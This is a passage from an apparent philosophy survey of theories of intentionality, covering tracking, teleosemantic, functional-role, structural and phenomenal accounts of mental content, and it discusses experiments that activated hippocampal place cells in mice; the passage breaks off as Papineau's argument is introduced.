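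Millikan doubts that the copy's present abilities could determine what its states are about. Suppose its RABBIT state represents whatever would cause it. In a theme park full of mechanical rabbits, the machines would cause it too. We could exclude the theme park by counting only normal conditions, but then we need to know which conditions are normal for the copy. For you, we can look at the conditions in which your ancestors lived and you learned to recognise rabbits, but the copy has no ancestors and hasn't learned anything.

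This is a good argument that the copy's present abilities can't give the state a precise content. But a state that responds to rabbits and convincing imitations, and not to trees, might still have a rough content, much as Bergman says of the frog's signal.

### A brain alone in space

Mendelovici and Bourget imagine a duplicate of your brain that, unlike Swampman, can't respond to its surroundings. It forms by chance in a box in space, which keeps it alive but prevents it from ever interacting with anything outside. It seems that this brain would at first share many of your mental states, though without stimulation it would soon diverge from yours. Yet its states don't detect or correspond to anything in its environment, so tracking theories imply that they have no content.

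This example threatens a tracking theory whether or not the theory relies on history. Shea's proposal doesn't help, because the brain can never learn from feedback. The example also threatens Fodor's original theory, even though that theory depends on what would cause a state and not on what has caused it. What would cause the brain's HORSE state depends on how we connected the brain to the world, and with suitable wiring, a ringing bell could cause it.

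A tracking theorist can deny that the isolated brain has thoughts. The brain is in much the same position as the victim of Descartes's demon, except that it has no demon to interact with. Anyone who accepts Burge's argument that perception depends on causal contact with a physical world has a reason to deny that the brain could share our perceptions.

Mendelovici and Bourget suggest that the opposing intuition might come from common sense or from a basic knowledge of the nervous system. Such knowledge supports the intuition only in part, because it gives us good reason to expect the same activity in both brains but doesn't establish whether the same activity is enough for the same content.

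### Would the copy be conscious?

It is harder to deny that the copy has experiences than that it has beliefs. Many philosophers think that what someone is experiencing depends only on her inner physical state at the time. If they are right, we can argue as follows:

1. If you have a sensation of red, so does your copy.
2. If the copy has a sensation of red, it seems to the copy that it is seeing something red.
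3. Seeming to see something red is an intentional state.
4. So the copy has at least one intentional state, although it has no history.

The same reasoning applies to the isolated brain. A defender of teleosemantics could reject the second premise, but it is hard to see how someone could have a sensation of red without anything seeming red to her. Alternatively, something may seem red to the copy, but this seeming is neither accurate nor inaccurate in the usual sense. That fits the traditional idea that we can't be wrong about how things seem to us. But if it seems to the copy that there is a red light ahead and there isn't one, the copy appears to be wrong about the light.

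Dretske rejected the first premise. He held that conscious experience is a kind of representation, so the natural facts that explain content might also explain consciousness. Since he also held that representation needs a history, he concluded that the copy would not be conscious. According to Peters, Tye at first thought that the copy would be conscious but later agreed with Dretske.

This position is consistent, but it implies that if the copy touched a hot stove, it would pull its hand away and scream without feeling anything. Peters argues that pain would then make no difference to behaviour, since the copy behaves the same way without it. Dretske could reply, as he did about the jay, that content explains how a brain state came to control a movement, not how it produces the movement now. On that account, the painfulness of a burn helps explain why you have the response but isn't what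 moves your hand, which is hard to believe.

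## Can a state's role in reasoning and action give it content?

According to functional role semantics, a state gets its content from its role in perception, reasoning and action. An exact copy of you would have no history, but from its first moment its inner states would affect one another just as yours do. Seeing dark clouds, for example, would lead it to pick up an umbrella by the same steps. On this view, the copy's states could have content straight away.

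Sellars proposed a theory of this kind in the 1950s. He held that an inner state has its content because its role in a person's thinking is like a sentence's role in a language. Chalmers's *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* (2021) traces the idea to Carnap's work in the 1930s. Gilbert Harman developed it from the 1970s, and Block's *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986) defended a version of it while admitting that it was more a framework for a theory than a theory.

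### The roles of AND and HORSE

The approach works best for logical words. Let AND be the inner symbol a woman uses to join two thoughts. She uses it like this:

- If she accepts P and accepts Q, she tends to accept P AND Q.
- If she accepts P AND Q, she tends to accept P and tends to accept Q.

Suppose instead that accepting P was enough to make her accept the combination, but accepting the combination did not make her accept P. The symbol would then work like *or*, so its role does seem to determine its meaning. A causal theory has more trouble here, because there is nothing in the world for AND to detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) raises the same difficulty about "of" and "unless".

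To count as naturalistic, the theory has to describe these roles without mentioning meaning. Block shows how it might do this for an inner symbol that means *if... then*. Suppose the symbol joins FELIX IS A CAT to FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. If the thinker's brain also contains FELIX IS A CAT, it tends to produce FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. If it contains FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, it tends to produce FELIX IS NOT A CAT. And if the question is whether Felix is an animal, it tends to search for FELIX IS A CAT. These are all tendencies of one inner sentence to cause or prevent another.

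A symbol's role includes only some of its effects. Block compares it with the culinary role of herring, which includes whatever affects human dining but not the fact that herring may amuse penguins. Similarly, the role of AND includes its part in inferences and decisions, but not how quickly someone makes them.

HORSE, too, has a role in reasoning and action. Seeing a certain shape leads to HORSE, which leads to ANIMAL and, combined with a wish to ride, leads someone to fetch a saddle. Such roles help to explain Lois Lane's surprise, since her SUPERMAN symbol leads to CAN FLY and her CLARK KENT symbol doesn't. But it is much harder to say which inferences give HORSE its meaning. If we count only those that look like definitions, such as the inference from CAT to ANIMAL, then CAT and DOG will have the same role. To tell them apart, we need inferences like the one from CAT to PURRS, which seem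 to rest on ordinary beliefs about cats.

### If every inference matters

This difficulty leads to an argument for holism, the view that the meaning of each word or concept depends on all the others:

1. Some of the inferences a person makes with HORSE are part of its meaning.
2. If some of them are, all of them are.
3. So all of them are.

Atomists such as Fodor deny the first premise. Molecularists deny the second, and hold that a concept's meaning depends on just a few others. Block gives the example of defining "chase" as "try to catch" in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*.

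If the conclusion is true, learning that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo changes what you mean by "elephant". It also changes your other concepts, because ELEPHANT is connected to ANIMAL, ANIMAL to KOALA and KOALA to AUSTRALIA. Two people who seem to disagree about whether dogs make good pets would not be disagreeing, since they would mean different things by "dog". And psychologists couldn't generalize about what thirsty people do when they believe there is water in front of them, because no two people would share that belief.

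A molecularist can avoid this by treating only some inferences as essential to a concept. This is easy for AND, which needs only the inferences listed above, but HORSE requires the line between definition and belief that Quine said nobody could draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have become more hopeful about drawing it, but critics reply that we can coherently doubt most of the inferences proposed. For example, someone who became convinced that horses are robots might stop inferring that they are animals, but she would still be thinking about horses, since otherwise her theory would not be a mistake about them.

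Fodor and Lepore raise a more basic problem in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*. We can understand endless new phrases because their meanings depend on the meanings of their parts and how we combine them. "Brown cow" gets its meaning from "brown" and "cow". But if a farmer thinks brown cows are dangerous, he will infer DANGEROUS from BROWN COW, but may not infer it from BROWN or COW alone. So the role of the phrase does not come from the roles of its parts.

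The argument also applies to Hartry Field's version of the theory, which defines a thought's role by how probable the thinker takes it to be, given each of her other thoughts. Suppose the farmer believes that there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, that 10 things are both, and that 9 of those 10 are dangerous and nothing else is. For him:

- P(dangerous | cow) = 9/1,000 = 0.009
- P(dangerous | brown) = 9/1,000 = 0.009
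- P(dangerous | brown cow) = 9/10 = 0.9

The third number doesn't follow from the first two. Fodor and Lepore conclude that we can't accept all three of these claims: meaning is inferential role, the meanings of phrases depend on their parts, and there is no principled line between definition and belief.

Block replied in 1993 that the role of COW can include the inference to *dangerous if brown*. The role of BROWN COW then follows from the roles of its parts. If we refuse to count this inference, we assume that some inferences don't affect meaning, which the holist denies. This is a good answer, but only a holist can give it, and the holist still has to explain how people ever agree or disagree.

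Many holists say that people's concepts only need to be similar. Block expected a scientific account of meaning to replace "same" and "different" with degrees of similarity, much as decision theorists replaced believing and not believing with degrees of belief. Similarity may be enough for DOG, since most of us think much the same about dogs. It is less convincing for OMAHA, if one person grew up there and another has only heard the name. Measuring similarity is also a problem. If your concept of a dog is like your neighbour's because you both infer that dogs are animals, then you must share the concept of an animal, and on the holist's view you don't.

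Matching your ANIMAL concept with your neighbour's by what they apply to would make similarity easy to define, since both apply to animals, but it relies on a connection with the world that inferences alone have not supplied.

### From inference to the world

Inferences relate one inner state to another, while the truth of a thought depends on how things are outside. Chalmers points out that we can often swap the contents of a thinker's symbols without affecting her inferences. Suppose she accepts HORSES ARE FASTER THAN COWS. We would normally take HORSES to be about horses and COWS to be about cows, but we could swap the two and take FASTER to mean *slower*. Her sentence then means that cows are slower than horses, which is true in exactly the same circumstances. If she reasons that whatever is FASTER than something FASTER than a COW is itself FASTER than a COW, her reasoning is equally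 good on either interpretation. We therefore can't tell from these inferences which interpretation is right.

Dretske compared the theory that a state's role gives it content to trying to make ice cream without cream. He thought the theory left out something content requires, the relation between inner states and external situations. Block agrees that this relation is needed, and his two-factor theory leaves it to the second factor, which might be causal.

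Adding a second factor explains how a state can refer to things in the world, but Fodor and Lepore ask what keeps the two factors together. They ask why a state couldn't have the role of WATER and refer to the number four. A causal theorist can rule out this case, because numbers don't cause anything, but will find it harder to rule out a state that leads people to drink, swim and put out fires but refers to horses. Presumably the experiences that trigger the state limit what it can refer to. If so, the factors are not really separate.

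Harman preferred a single factor. He counted perceiving and acting on external things as part of a state's role, so that the concept *red* is partly a matter of seeing red objects. Block calls such roles "long-armed" and describes an astronaut who lands in a sea of XYZ on Twin Earth and radios home that he is surrounded by water. His WATER state is now connected with XYZ, so on this view his message should be true. Harman avoided this result by counting only the state's connections in normal circumstances. To explain how someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still think about elms, he included the concept's role in the minds of experts. Block objects that the role then amounts to a theory of reference, and differs only in name from the second factor in Block's own theory.

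Chalmers instead proposes two tiers of states. The first consists of simple states, mostly perceptual, that get their content without inference, perhaps in the way Neander describes. The second includes most of our concepts and gets its content from inferences that begin in the first. His model is a method Carnap suggested in 1955 for finding out what someone means by "horse". We describe or show her many possible cases and ask of each whether it is a horse.

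People can be wrong about cases, as the woman was about the cow at night, so Chalmers accepts that the method needs a lot of idealisation. But it has an advantage over simple causal theories, because the woman's own inferences can correct the mistake that the cow's appearance caused. If we tell her everything about the animal's shape, its udder and its parents, she will say that it isn't a horse. The method depends on her already having states that represent shapes and udders, and the first-tier theory has to explain those states.

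### Maps and their limits

Besides supporting inferences, relations among inner states in the brain may mirror relations among the things those states represent. Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, explain this kind of representation, called structural representation, using a map of the New York subway, on which the lines between dots match the connections between stations.

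A small example shows how much such mirroring can determine about a state's content. Suppose an animal has three brain cells, A, B and C. A and B are linked, meaning that each tends to activate the other. B and C are also linked, but A and C are not. The animal lives in a corridor with a door, a table and a window, in that order. We want to pair each cell with a place so that linked cells go with neighbouring places.

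| A | B | C | Do the links match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Table | Window | Yes |
| Window | Table | Door | Yes |
| Door | Window | Table | No |
| Table | Window | Door | No |
| Table | Door | Window | No |
| Window | Door | Table | No |

Given the structure, B must go with the table, but A could go with either the door or the window. With ten cells in a chain and ten places in a row, there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, and exactly two still work. If the strength of the links also matched the distances, and the table was closer to the door than to the window, only one pairing would work.

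Even then, the structure would not establish that the cells represent this corridor, because they would also match any other three things with the same spacing, such as three stations on a railway line or three events in a day. A theory therefore needs some way to choose among the things a structure resembles.

The psychologist Randy Gallistel adds two conditions. Information flowing from the thing represented to the representation must cause the match, and the system must use the representation to deal successfully with that thing. If A became active whenever the animal stood at the door, and the animal used the cells to find its way along the corridor, both doubts would disappear.

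Shea builds use into a more general theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). To find out what an inner state represents, we can proceed in three steps:

1. Identify a task that the system has the function of performing and performs reliably in varied circumstances.
2. Find the inner states that the system processes in order to perform it.
3. Ask which correlations or structural correspondences between those states and the world explain its success.

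A frog catches food partly because certain cells correlate with prey, so a correlation gives those cells their content. A rat planning a route may depend on a correspondence instead. Cells that are active together stand for places close together, and the rat can use this to choose a path. Suppose the animal in the corridor starts at the door and reaches food by the window by activating A, then B, then C, and moving accordingly. If we took C to stand for the door, we could not explain why this procedure leads to food.

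Shea's theory specifies what a representation needs besides the right structure, and on this theory inner relations and outer success can both contribute to content. However, the contents it assigns depend on which task we choose, and Frances Egan has objected that they play no role in explanation.

Defining content by a state's role also makes content depend on facts about use that are hard to establish. Baker and colleagues distinguish information that is useful and easy to read from information that the system uses. A scientist might be able to use the activity of a rat's brain cells to tell where the rat is, even if the rat made no use of that activity.

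### Moving a mouse by moving its map

Many cells in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, fire mainly when an animal is in a particular place. Neuroscientists call them place cells and have long suggested that together they form a cognitive map. Most of the evidence was correlational until Robinson, Descamps and colleagues activated chosen place cells in mice and watched what the mice did (*Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, 2020).

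The researchers held each mouse's head still while the mouse ran on a wheel, which moved it along a two-metre track in virtual reality. To get sugar water, the mouse had to wait for three seconds in a reward zone near the end and lick at least three times. It failed the trial if it licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the back wall. The mice succeeded on 61% of trials before stimulation.

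In each session the researchers recorded about 600 cells, of which about 140 were place cells. They picked out two groups of place cells: those that fired in the reward zone and those that fired near the start of the track. Then, each time the mouse passed the middle of the track, they activated one of these groups with a laser for about a second. In other sessions they activated cells that were not place cells, or none.

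| Cells activated | Sessions | Licking in mid-track | Time spent beyond the reward zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-zone place cells | 12 | Increased | Decreased |
| Start-zone place cells | 9 | No increase | Increased |
| Cells that were not place cells | 10 | No increase | No clear change |
| None | 12 | No increase | No clear change |

On average, only about 15 reward-zone cells responded to the laser in a session, yet the mice began licking as though they had reached the reward. The more of these cells responded, the more the licking increased. General excitement of the brain can't explain this, because activating a larger number of other cells did not have the same effect. A few of the target cells may have responded to rewards rather than places, but Robinson and colleagues estimate that there were only one or two such cells per session.

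This is strong evidence that the mice use place cells, as Shea's theory requires, but weaker evidence that they use them as a map. A switch that made a mouse lick whenever certain cells fired would produce the same licking, even if the relations among the cells didn't matter. Activating the start-zone cells was more revealing, because the mice then ran too far more often, even though the laser had been off for some time. One explanation the researchers suggest is that the mice were partly keeping track of how far they had come, and the stimulation set their estimate back towards the start. If so, activating the cells changed where the mouse took itself to be, which in turn affected its later behaviour.

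The results need some caution because stimulating some cells with a laser can also change the activity of others. Robinson and colleagues found that their stimulation also suppressed other place cells and changed where some of them fired afterwards. *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity* (Jou, Hurtado and colleagues, 2025) describes a different experiment on mice, in which activating cells involved in a memory led the surrounding network to respond with its own patterns of activity, while place cells kept firing in the same places. So we can't assume that only the cells under the laser carry the relevant content.

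### Plants with clocks

Philosophers have argued for decades about what the magnets in Dretske's marine bacteria represent. Morgan and Piccinini think these philosophers skipped the question of whether the magnets represent anything at all. The magnets turn the bacterium in a certain direction, but it isn't clear that they stand in for anything, as a map stands in for a city. Theories based on information and function explain what content a representation has. Unless they also specify what role a state must play to be a representation, they will attribute content to far too many things.

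William Ramsey had made this point in 2007. He distinguished structural representations from what he called receptors, which merely respond to something and set off the next step, like the sensor in an automatic tap. He thought neuroscientists mostly find receptors, including place cells, and wrongly call them representations.

Morgan and Piccinini answer that a place cell is part of a larger network. In a 1997 model by Alexei Samsonovich and Bruce McNaughton, signals about the animal's speed and direction move a patch of activity through this network as the animal moves, so that the patch's position corresponds to the animal's. A single cell may be no more than a receptor, but it would be hard to explain how the whole network helps the animal navigate unless we treat the network as a map.

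Artiga (2026) uses the name "structuralism" for the view that structural representations differ significantly from detectors and are representations because a system exploits their structure. Morgan and Piccinini doubt that the two differ significantly. A car's oil light has two states, on and off, which match two states of the oil. So even this simple detector mirrors the structure of what it detects and counts as a structural representation by Gallistel's definition. This seems right about the definition, but it means that the bacteria's magnets count as representations too, and Morgan and Piccinini had begun by complaining about theories that include them.

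Morgan and Piccinini accept an even more surprising example of a genuine representation, the internal clock found in many plants. The clock's cycle matches the cycle of day and night. Light keeps it on time, and the plant uses it to turn its leaves towards the sun, so the clock meets all of Gallistel's conditions. They conclude that the mistake was to think that every representation is mental.

This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it means that a theory of representation is not yet a theory of thought. Unlike a thought, a plant's clock can't be about a centaur, even though it can be wrong about the time of day. Morgan and Piccinini explain thoughts about centaurs as the old reply explained thoughts about unicorns, and their explanation faces the same difficulties. They expect neuroscientists to explain thought as biologists explained life, by finding the mechanisms particular to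 living things rather than by broadening the definition of "alive" to include rocks. Their account deliberately leaves out consciousness, which some philosophers think is the source of intentionality.

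## Does intentionality come from consciousness?

There is something it is like to see a red cube, and philosophers call this felt side of the mind phenomenal consciousness. A plant presumably lacks it, even though the plant's internal clock can be wrong about the time of day. According to phenomenal intentionality theories, your experience is about a red cube because of what it is like to have that experience, not because of its causes, history or role in reasoning.

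Many philosophers used to divide the mind into states that feel like something, such as pains and other sensations, and states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires. Phenomenal intentionality theorists reject this division. In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel traces the term "phenomenal intentionality" to two papers that circulated in the late 1990s, one by Brian Loar and one by Terence Horgan and John Tienson. Loar had already discussed the idea in 1987, and Kriegel suspects that Brentano and his students were concerned with it too.

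Defenders of these theories make one or more of three claims:

- Some intentionality consists in experience, so that having a certain experience is enough for representing something.
- All other intentionality derives from the intentionality of experience.
- There is no other intentionality.

Most accept that some intentionality consists in experience and that the rest derives from it. The usual labels are confusing. In 2014 Mendelovici and Bourget used "strong" for the view that all other intentionality derives from experience. In *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2022), they call that view "moderate" and use "strong" for the view that all intentionality consists in experience.

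### What an experience presents

Horgan and Tienson describe seeing a red pen on a table, with a red chair a little way behind it. The red seems to belong to the pen and the chair, and these seem to be at different distances from you in a room. They argue that we can't separate what the experience is like from the scene it presents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) sets out a related argument by Charles Siewert. Applied to the pen, it goes like this:

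1. If you have an experience that feels just like this one, it looks to you as if there is a red pen in front of you.
2. If it looks that way, you are accurate if there is a red pen there and inaccurate if there isn't.
3. So what the experience is like is enough to make you accurate or inaccurate.
4. A state that makes you accurate or inaccurate has intentional content.
5. So the experience has content because of what it is like.

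A critic could say that we always interpret our experiences, and that only the interpretation can be accurate. Siewert argues against this, and it does seem that a pen can look red to you before you interpret the experience. Brie Gertler's objection is harder to answer. She suggests that representing a red pen might automatically produce the experience, instead of the other way round. Dretske held a view of this kind, explaining consciousness as a form of representation. The argument gives good reason to think that experience and content go together in perception, but it doesn't establish which depends on which.

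Some defenders of the view that intentionality comes from consciousness appeal to a brain in a vat. Unlike the isolated brain in space, this brain gets from a computer exactly the stimulation that a normal woman's brain receives. When the woman believes she is lying on a beach sipping a frappé, the brain seems to believe the same about itself, and to be wrong. If so, their thoughts have the same content, even though hers track beaches and the brain's track states of a computer. Robert Wilson replies that this judgement comes from philosophical theory, and that opponents of the view are likely to reject it.

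Horgan and Tienson try to extend the result from perception to thought. Suppose two people have exactly the same experiences throughout their lives. They share the contents of their perceptions. Horgan and Tienson argue that they therefore share their beliefs about what they perceive, and as a result many of their other beliefs. This argument relies on there being something it is like to think and to accept a thought as true. Even if it succeeds and experience is enough for most of our intentionality, some unconscious states might still have content of their own.

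### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts. Quine used this example in 1960 to argue that nothing settles which of the two a foreign speaker's word means. In *The Quality of Thought*, Pitt (2024) uses it against causal theories of content. Any rabbit is also a collection of undetached rabbit parts, so the concept RABBIT has the same causal relations to both, and natural selection can't separate them either.

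Kripke gave a similar example about arithmetic. Suppose a girl has never added numbers as large as 57. Her past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for smaller numbers and gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more, so 57 quus 68 is 5 rather than 125. Knowing how she would answer that sum wouldn't show that she means addition, because her abilities are finite and a different rule could always depart from addition beyond their limit.

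Mendelovici and Bourget raise the same problem for functional roles, since a swap like the one between HORSES and COWS leaves every inference as good as before. One reply, from David Lewis, is that the correct interpretation is the one that picks out more natural properties. Mendelovici and Bourget doubt that this is enough, because it is unclear why naturalness should determine what a symbol is about.

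The examples suggest an argument for phenomenal intentionality:

1. Our thoughts are definitely about rabbits and not rabbit parts, and about addition and not quaddition.
2. Causes, functions and roles don't settle this.
3. What it is like to think about rabbits differs from what it is like to think about rabbit parts.
4. So experience is what settles it.

We may be able to accept some indeterminacy in what a frog represents, but most people are confident that they can tell these thoughts apart in their own minds. Pitt adds that we would never have noticed the puzzle if we couldn't tell them apart.

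The argument can easily prove too much. If the second premise covers every physical fact, then experience can't be physical, since otherwise some physical facts would determine content. Adam Pautz, who also thinks intentionality comes from consciousness, objects to the argument partly for this reason. A physicalist could still accept the argument by limiting the premise to causes, functions and roles, and saying that some other feature of the brain makes a thought feel as it does and so gives it its content. But the physicalist would then need to explain why that feature can determine content when the others can't.

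It is also unclear how an experience could pick out addition. Addition gives an answer for every pair of numbers, whereas the girl has at most a brief sense of understanding what "plus" means. Saying that this is what it is like to think of addition, and that thinking of quaddition would feel different, only restates the fact that needed explaining.

### Is there something it is like to think?

The third premise requires thoughts to have a distinctive feel, beyond the words and images that go with them. Galen Strawson compares two people listening to the news in French, only one of whom knows the language. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences differ, and he concludes that there is an experience of understanding. Horgan and Tienson use the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to see you. They hold that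 switching from one meaning to the other changes your experience, even though the words in your head stay the same.

Opponents agree that there is a difference, but say it comes from mental images, emotions or the way we group the sounds. To rule these out, Mendelovici imagines someone who uses "megagon", the word for a million-sided figure, to mean a thousand-sided one. He thinks "that's a megagon" while looking at a thousand-sided figure, and you think the same words while looking at a million-sided one. Both figures look like circles, so you and he have much the same images. If your experiences still differ, the difference probably comes from the thoughts themselves. But it is not at all obvious that the experiences do differ.

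As an experiment on himself, Wilson thought that George Bush was president, and noticed images and sounds from one of Bush's televised speeches. After a break he had the same thought again and noticed nothing distinctive. This is a problem for the view that each content has one feel of its own. It is less of a problem if several different experiences can give a thought the same content, but Wilson's second thought doesn't seem to have come with any suitable experience.

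Pitt has an argument that relies less on such reports. You can usually tell, without inference, that you are thinking and not seeing, and that you are thinking one thing and not another. He argues that you can do this only because each thought has its own kind of experience, which is its content. Joseph Levine replies that you might just form, without inference, a second state that represents what you are thinking. This resembles the reliable connection that would let Dick, in Sellars's story, report his thoughts. Pitt thinks Levine's proposal works only if thoughts have a feel, but he hasn't shown that a reliable connection wouldn't be enough.

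### Colours and sweeteners

Mendelovici and Bourget think the best reason to accept their view is that tracking theories give the wrong contents for ordinary perceptions. A ripe tomato looks a vivid, warm red. As far as physics is concerned, its surface has something like a disposition to reflect mainly light with a wavelength of around 650 nanometres. If an experience of red represents what it tracks, it represents this disposition or something similar. They argue that it doesn't:

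1. The red we see is vivid and warm, and it isn't a disposition.
2. The property that the experience tracks is a disposition involving wavelengths, and it isn't vivid or warm.
3. If one property has features that another lacks, they are different properties.
4. So the experience doesn't represent the property it tracks.

Colours also appear to have a structure that reflectances lack. Purple looks like a mixture of red and blue, while pure blue doesn't look like a mixture of anything, and nothing in the way surfaces reflect light matches this difference. Pautz gives a similar example about taste. Some stereoisomers of the sweetener aspartame (molecules with the same atoms joined in the same order but arranged differently in space) are chemically very similar to it but taste very different. Conversely, a wide variety of chemicals taste bitter.

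On a phenomenal theory, an experience represents colours just as they look. If no surface has the colour properties that the experience represents, everyone who sees a red tomato misrepresents its colour, even in good light. Mendelovici and Bourget are willing to accept this, which means giving up the common assumption that people with healthy eyes usually see colours correctly.

A tracking theorist can reply that we know a single property in two ways, through vision and through physics, much as Lois Lane knows one man as Superman and as Clark Kent. Mendelovici and Bourget answer that there is little reason to believe this except that it would save the theory. They add that if the way vision presents red explains everything we recognise as the experience's content, the reflectance explains nothing.

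Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, suggests a better defence. He identifies colours with physical properties of objects, and says that colours can still look more or less alike than they physically are. The similarity may be between our experiences rather than between the things they represent. The words "cat" and "cot" look alike, though cats are nothing like cots. Similarly, the large difference in taste between aspartame and its stereoisomers may lie in how we taste them.

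This defence works well for similarities between tastes, but less well for the redness of the tomato, because the red seems to be on the tomato and not in our way of seeing it. The tracking theorist has to say that we are wrong about our own experience. The phenomenal theorist has to say instead that we are wrong about tomatoes, and it isn't clear that this is easier to believe.

### Beliefs nobody is thinking about

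Five minutes ago you presumably believed that monkeys like bananas, although you weren't thinking about monkeys. You will still believe it in dreamless sleep. No phenomenal intentionality theorist seems to hold that such standing beliefs are experiences, so these theorists have to say either that the beliefs get their content from experience or that they have no content.

Searle proposed that a standing belief is a disposition to have conscious thoughts, and gets its content from them. Christopher Peacocke objected that this ignores behaviour. A manager might sincerely think that women are as capable as men whenever the question comes up, but regularly pass over better qualified women. We would naturally say that he has an unconscious sexist belief, yet he has no disposition to think the corresponding thought.

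Kriegel deals with such cases by appealing to an ideal interpreter, who is perfectly rational and knows all the facts about the manager's experiences, brain and behaviour. An unconscious state has a content if this interpreter would attribute that content to it. The interpretation is conscious, so the content still derives from experience. This gives a plausible answer about the manager, but it makes his belief depend on the experience of someone who need not exist. The interpreter would presumably attribute the belief because of facts such as how the state affects whom he hires. A functional role theorist will say that those facts give the state its content and the interpreter only recognises it.

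Strawson prefers to deny that standing beliefs have content. He says that to have a belief "is not to be in any contentful mental state", but only to be disposed to be in one. Mendelovici and Bourget agree, because a disposition to do something is a different kind of thing from doing it. They admit that this depends on how we define intentionality. They define it by pointing to conscious thoughts and visual experiences, which we can notice in ourselves. If they had included standing beliefs among their examples, they would probably have concluded that these beliefs have derived content. So the denial is less drastic than it sounds, but their choice of examples also makes it easier to conclude that all intentionality is conscious.

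### Unconscious vision

Scientists attribute content to many states that never become conscious, such as early stages of visual processing and our tacit knowledge of grammar. Searle argues that most of these states have no content. Every intentional state presents its object in a particular way, as Lois's beliefs do, and he holds that only consciousness can determine which way. He concludes that a state that could not become conscious cannot have content, and he recognises that this conflicts with much of cognitive science. A functional role theorist can reject his argument, since Lois's SUPERMAN and CLARK KENT symbols have different effects whether or not she is conscious of them.

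Martin Davies gives the example of the 2.5D sketch, a stage in Marr's theory of vision that represents the depth and orientation of visible surfaces. The sketch seems to have content, although we could never become conscious of it in any ordinary sense. Horgan and his colleagues can say that it has content because it belongs to a network that includes conscious states. Bourget supports this kind of view by observing that such low-level systems don't seem to represent anything when we consider them outside the organism. But on this view, the same processing could guide an unconscious creature around obstacles without having any content, even though the scientific explanation of how the creature avoided them would be the same as for a conscious one.

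Bourget and Pitt suggest instead that some of these states may be experiences we are unaware of. You aren't aware of your neighbour's experiences, and parts of your brain might have experiences you can't detect either. This is most plausible for blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things they say they can't see. Mendelovici and Bourget doubt that this suggestion could cover everything from edge detection to grammar.

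They prefer to say that these states lack intentionality but still track things and have functional roles. Vision scientists can keep all their explanations, and even the word "representation", as long as they don't assume that they are studying the same thing we find in conscious thought. This view avoids conflict with the science, but it concedes a good deal to the naturalistic theories. The place cells that sent mice past their reward would have some kind of content, or something very like it, that doesn't depend on experience. The two sides would still disagree about whether conscious thought needs anything more.

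### Abstract thoughts and particular people

Suppose you tell a colleague that mental properties supervene on physical ones, and she asks what you mean. You say that any two possible worlds that are physically alike must be mentally alike. You probably weren't thinking about possible worlds when you first spoke. Mendelovici and Bourget say that you had only the gist in mind. The full definition belongs to your thought in a looser sense, because you were disposed to give it if asked.

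This is a plausible description of how people think about difficult subjects. But people often explain their own ideas badly, so the explanation must be one you would give in good conditions, when you are alert and have time to reflect. As with Stampe's normal conditions for perception, we have to specify these conditions without defining them as the ones in which you get the content right. Burge's patient would also have explained "arthritis" wrongly however long he reflected. Mendelovici and Bourget could take into account his willingness to accept the doctor's correction, but then what he is thinking depends partly on what the doctor knows.

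Reference to particular people raises a different problem. Alice and Twin Alice live on matching planets and have exactly the same experiences. Each has a brother called Bob and thinks "Bob is happy". Each woman's thought is true if her own brother is happy, so experience can't explain the difference between their thoughts. Loar and others say that experience gives the two women the same narrow content, perhaps that the person called Bob around here is happy, and that their surroundings then determine which man each is thinking about. Siewert and Pitt deny that there is wide content, and say instead that the shared content applies to different men. On either view, experience alone doesn't connect Alice's thought to her brother.

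### Does the theory replace one mystery with another?

According to Pitt, Fodor once called it "intellectual suicide" to tie intentionality to experience. Fodor wanted to explain intentionality in terms that the natural sciences already use, and nobody has explained consciousness in those terms. Explaining intentionality by consciousness might therefore seem to make the problem worse.

Kriegel replies by separating two tasks. The first is to find out where intentionality originally comes from and how other things acquire it. The second is to fit it into the world that natural science describes. Tracking theorists attempt both at once, but one can do the first without the second. Biologists, for example, learned a great deal by explaining inheritance in terms of genes before they knew what genes were made of. Consciousness might turn out to be a kind of tracking, in which case a phenomenal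 theory and a tracking theory could both be true.

Mendelovici and Bourget have already argued that physicalism gives us no reason to reject their theory, whether or not consciousness is physical. They then distinguish naturalism about what exists from naturalism as a method, which requires us to account for the evidence, whatever it supports. They argue that tracking theories get the content of colour experience wrong, and that appealing only to scientifically respectable entities and properties doesn't make up for false predictions. They conclude that naturalism may favour phenomenal theories.

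Mendelovici and Bourget are right about the method, but the evidence is less clear than their argument suggests. Papineau would deny that tracking theories make a false prediction about colour, since he explains the mismatch differently. Mendelovici and Bourget also treat the two sides' problem cases differently. They don't let a tracking theorist deny that we represent colours as they look, but they allow themselves to deny that a sleeping person's beliefs have content. Their reason is that nobody finds it obvious, before doing philosophy, that such beliefs have the same kind of intentionality as experience. That is fair, but most people do find it obvious that the beliefs are about something.

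Pitt recommends setting aside the question of naturalism. He argues that we know we have experiences and can study their varieties and structure without knowing how they are related to the brain. This is reasonable advice about research, but it doesn't tell us how an experience comes to be about anything. Some defenders think that this has no further explanation. Pautz holds that conscious subjects stand in a basic relation to what they represent, and that nothing physical explains this relation. Papineau grants that this view is coherent but calls it "a kind of magic".

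### Could experience represent nothing by itself?

Papineau accepts that experiences feel like something and that they represent things, but denies that they represent things because of how they feel. Papineau (2023), in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, compares them with the sentence "Elvis once visited Paris". The marks on the page represent something about Elvis, but the same marks could have meant something else or nothing at all. Similarly, what it is like to see a yellow ball is an intrinsic feature of the person who sees it. It represents a yellow ball only because such experiences normally occur when there is one and lead people to act accordingly. His argument is:

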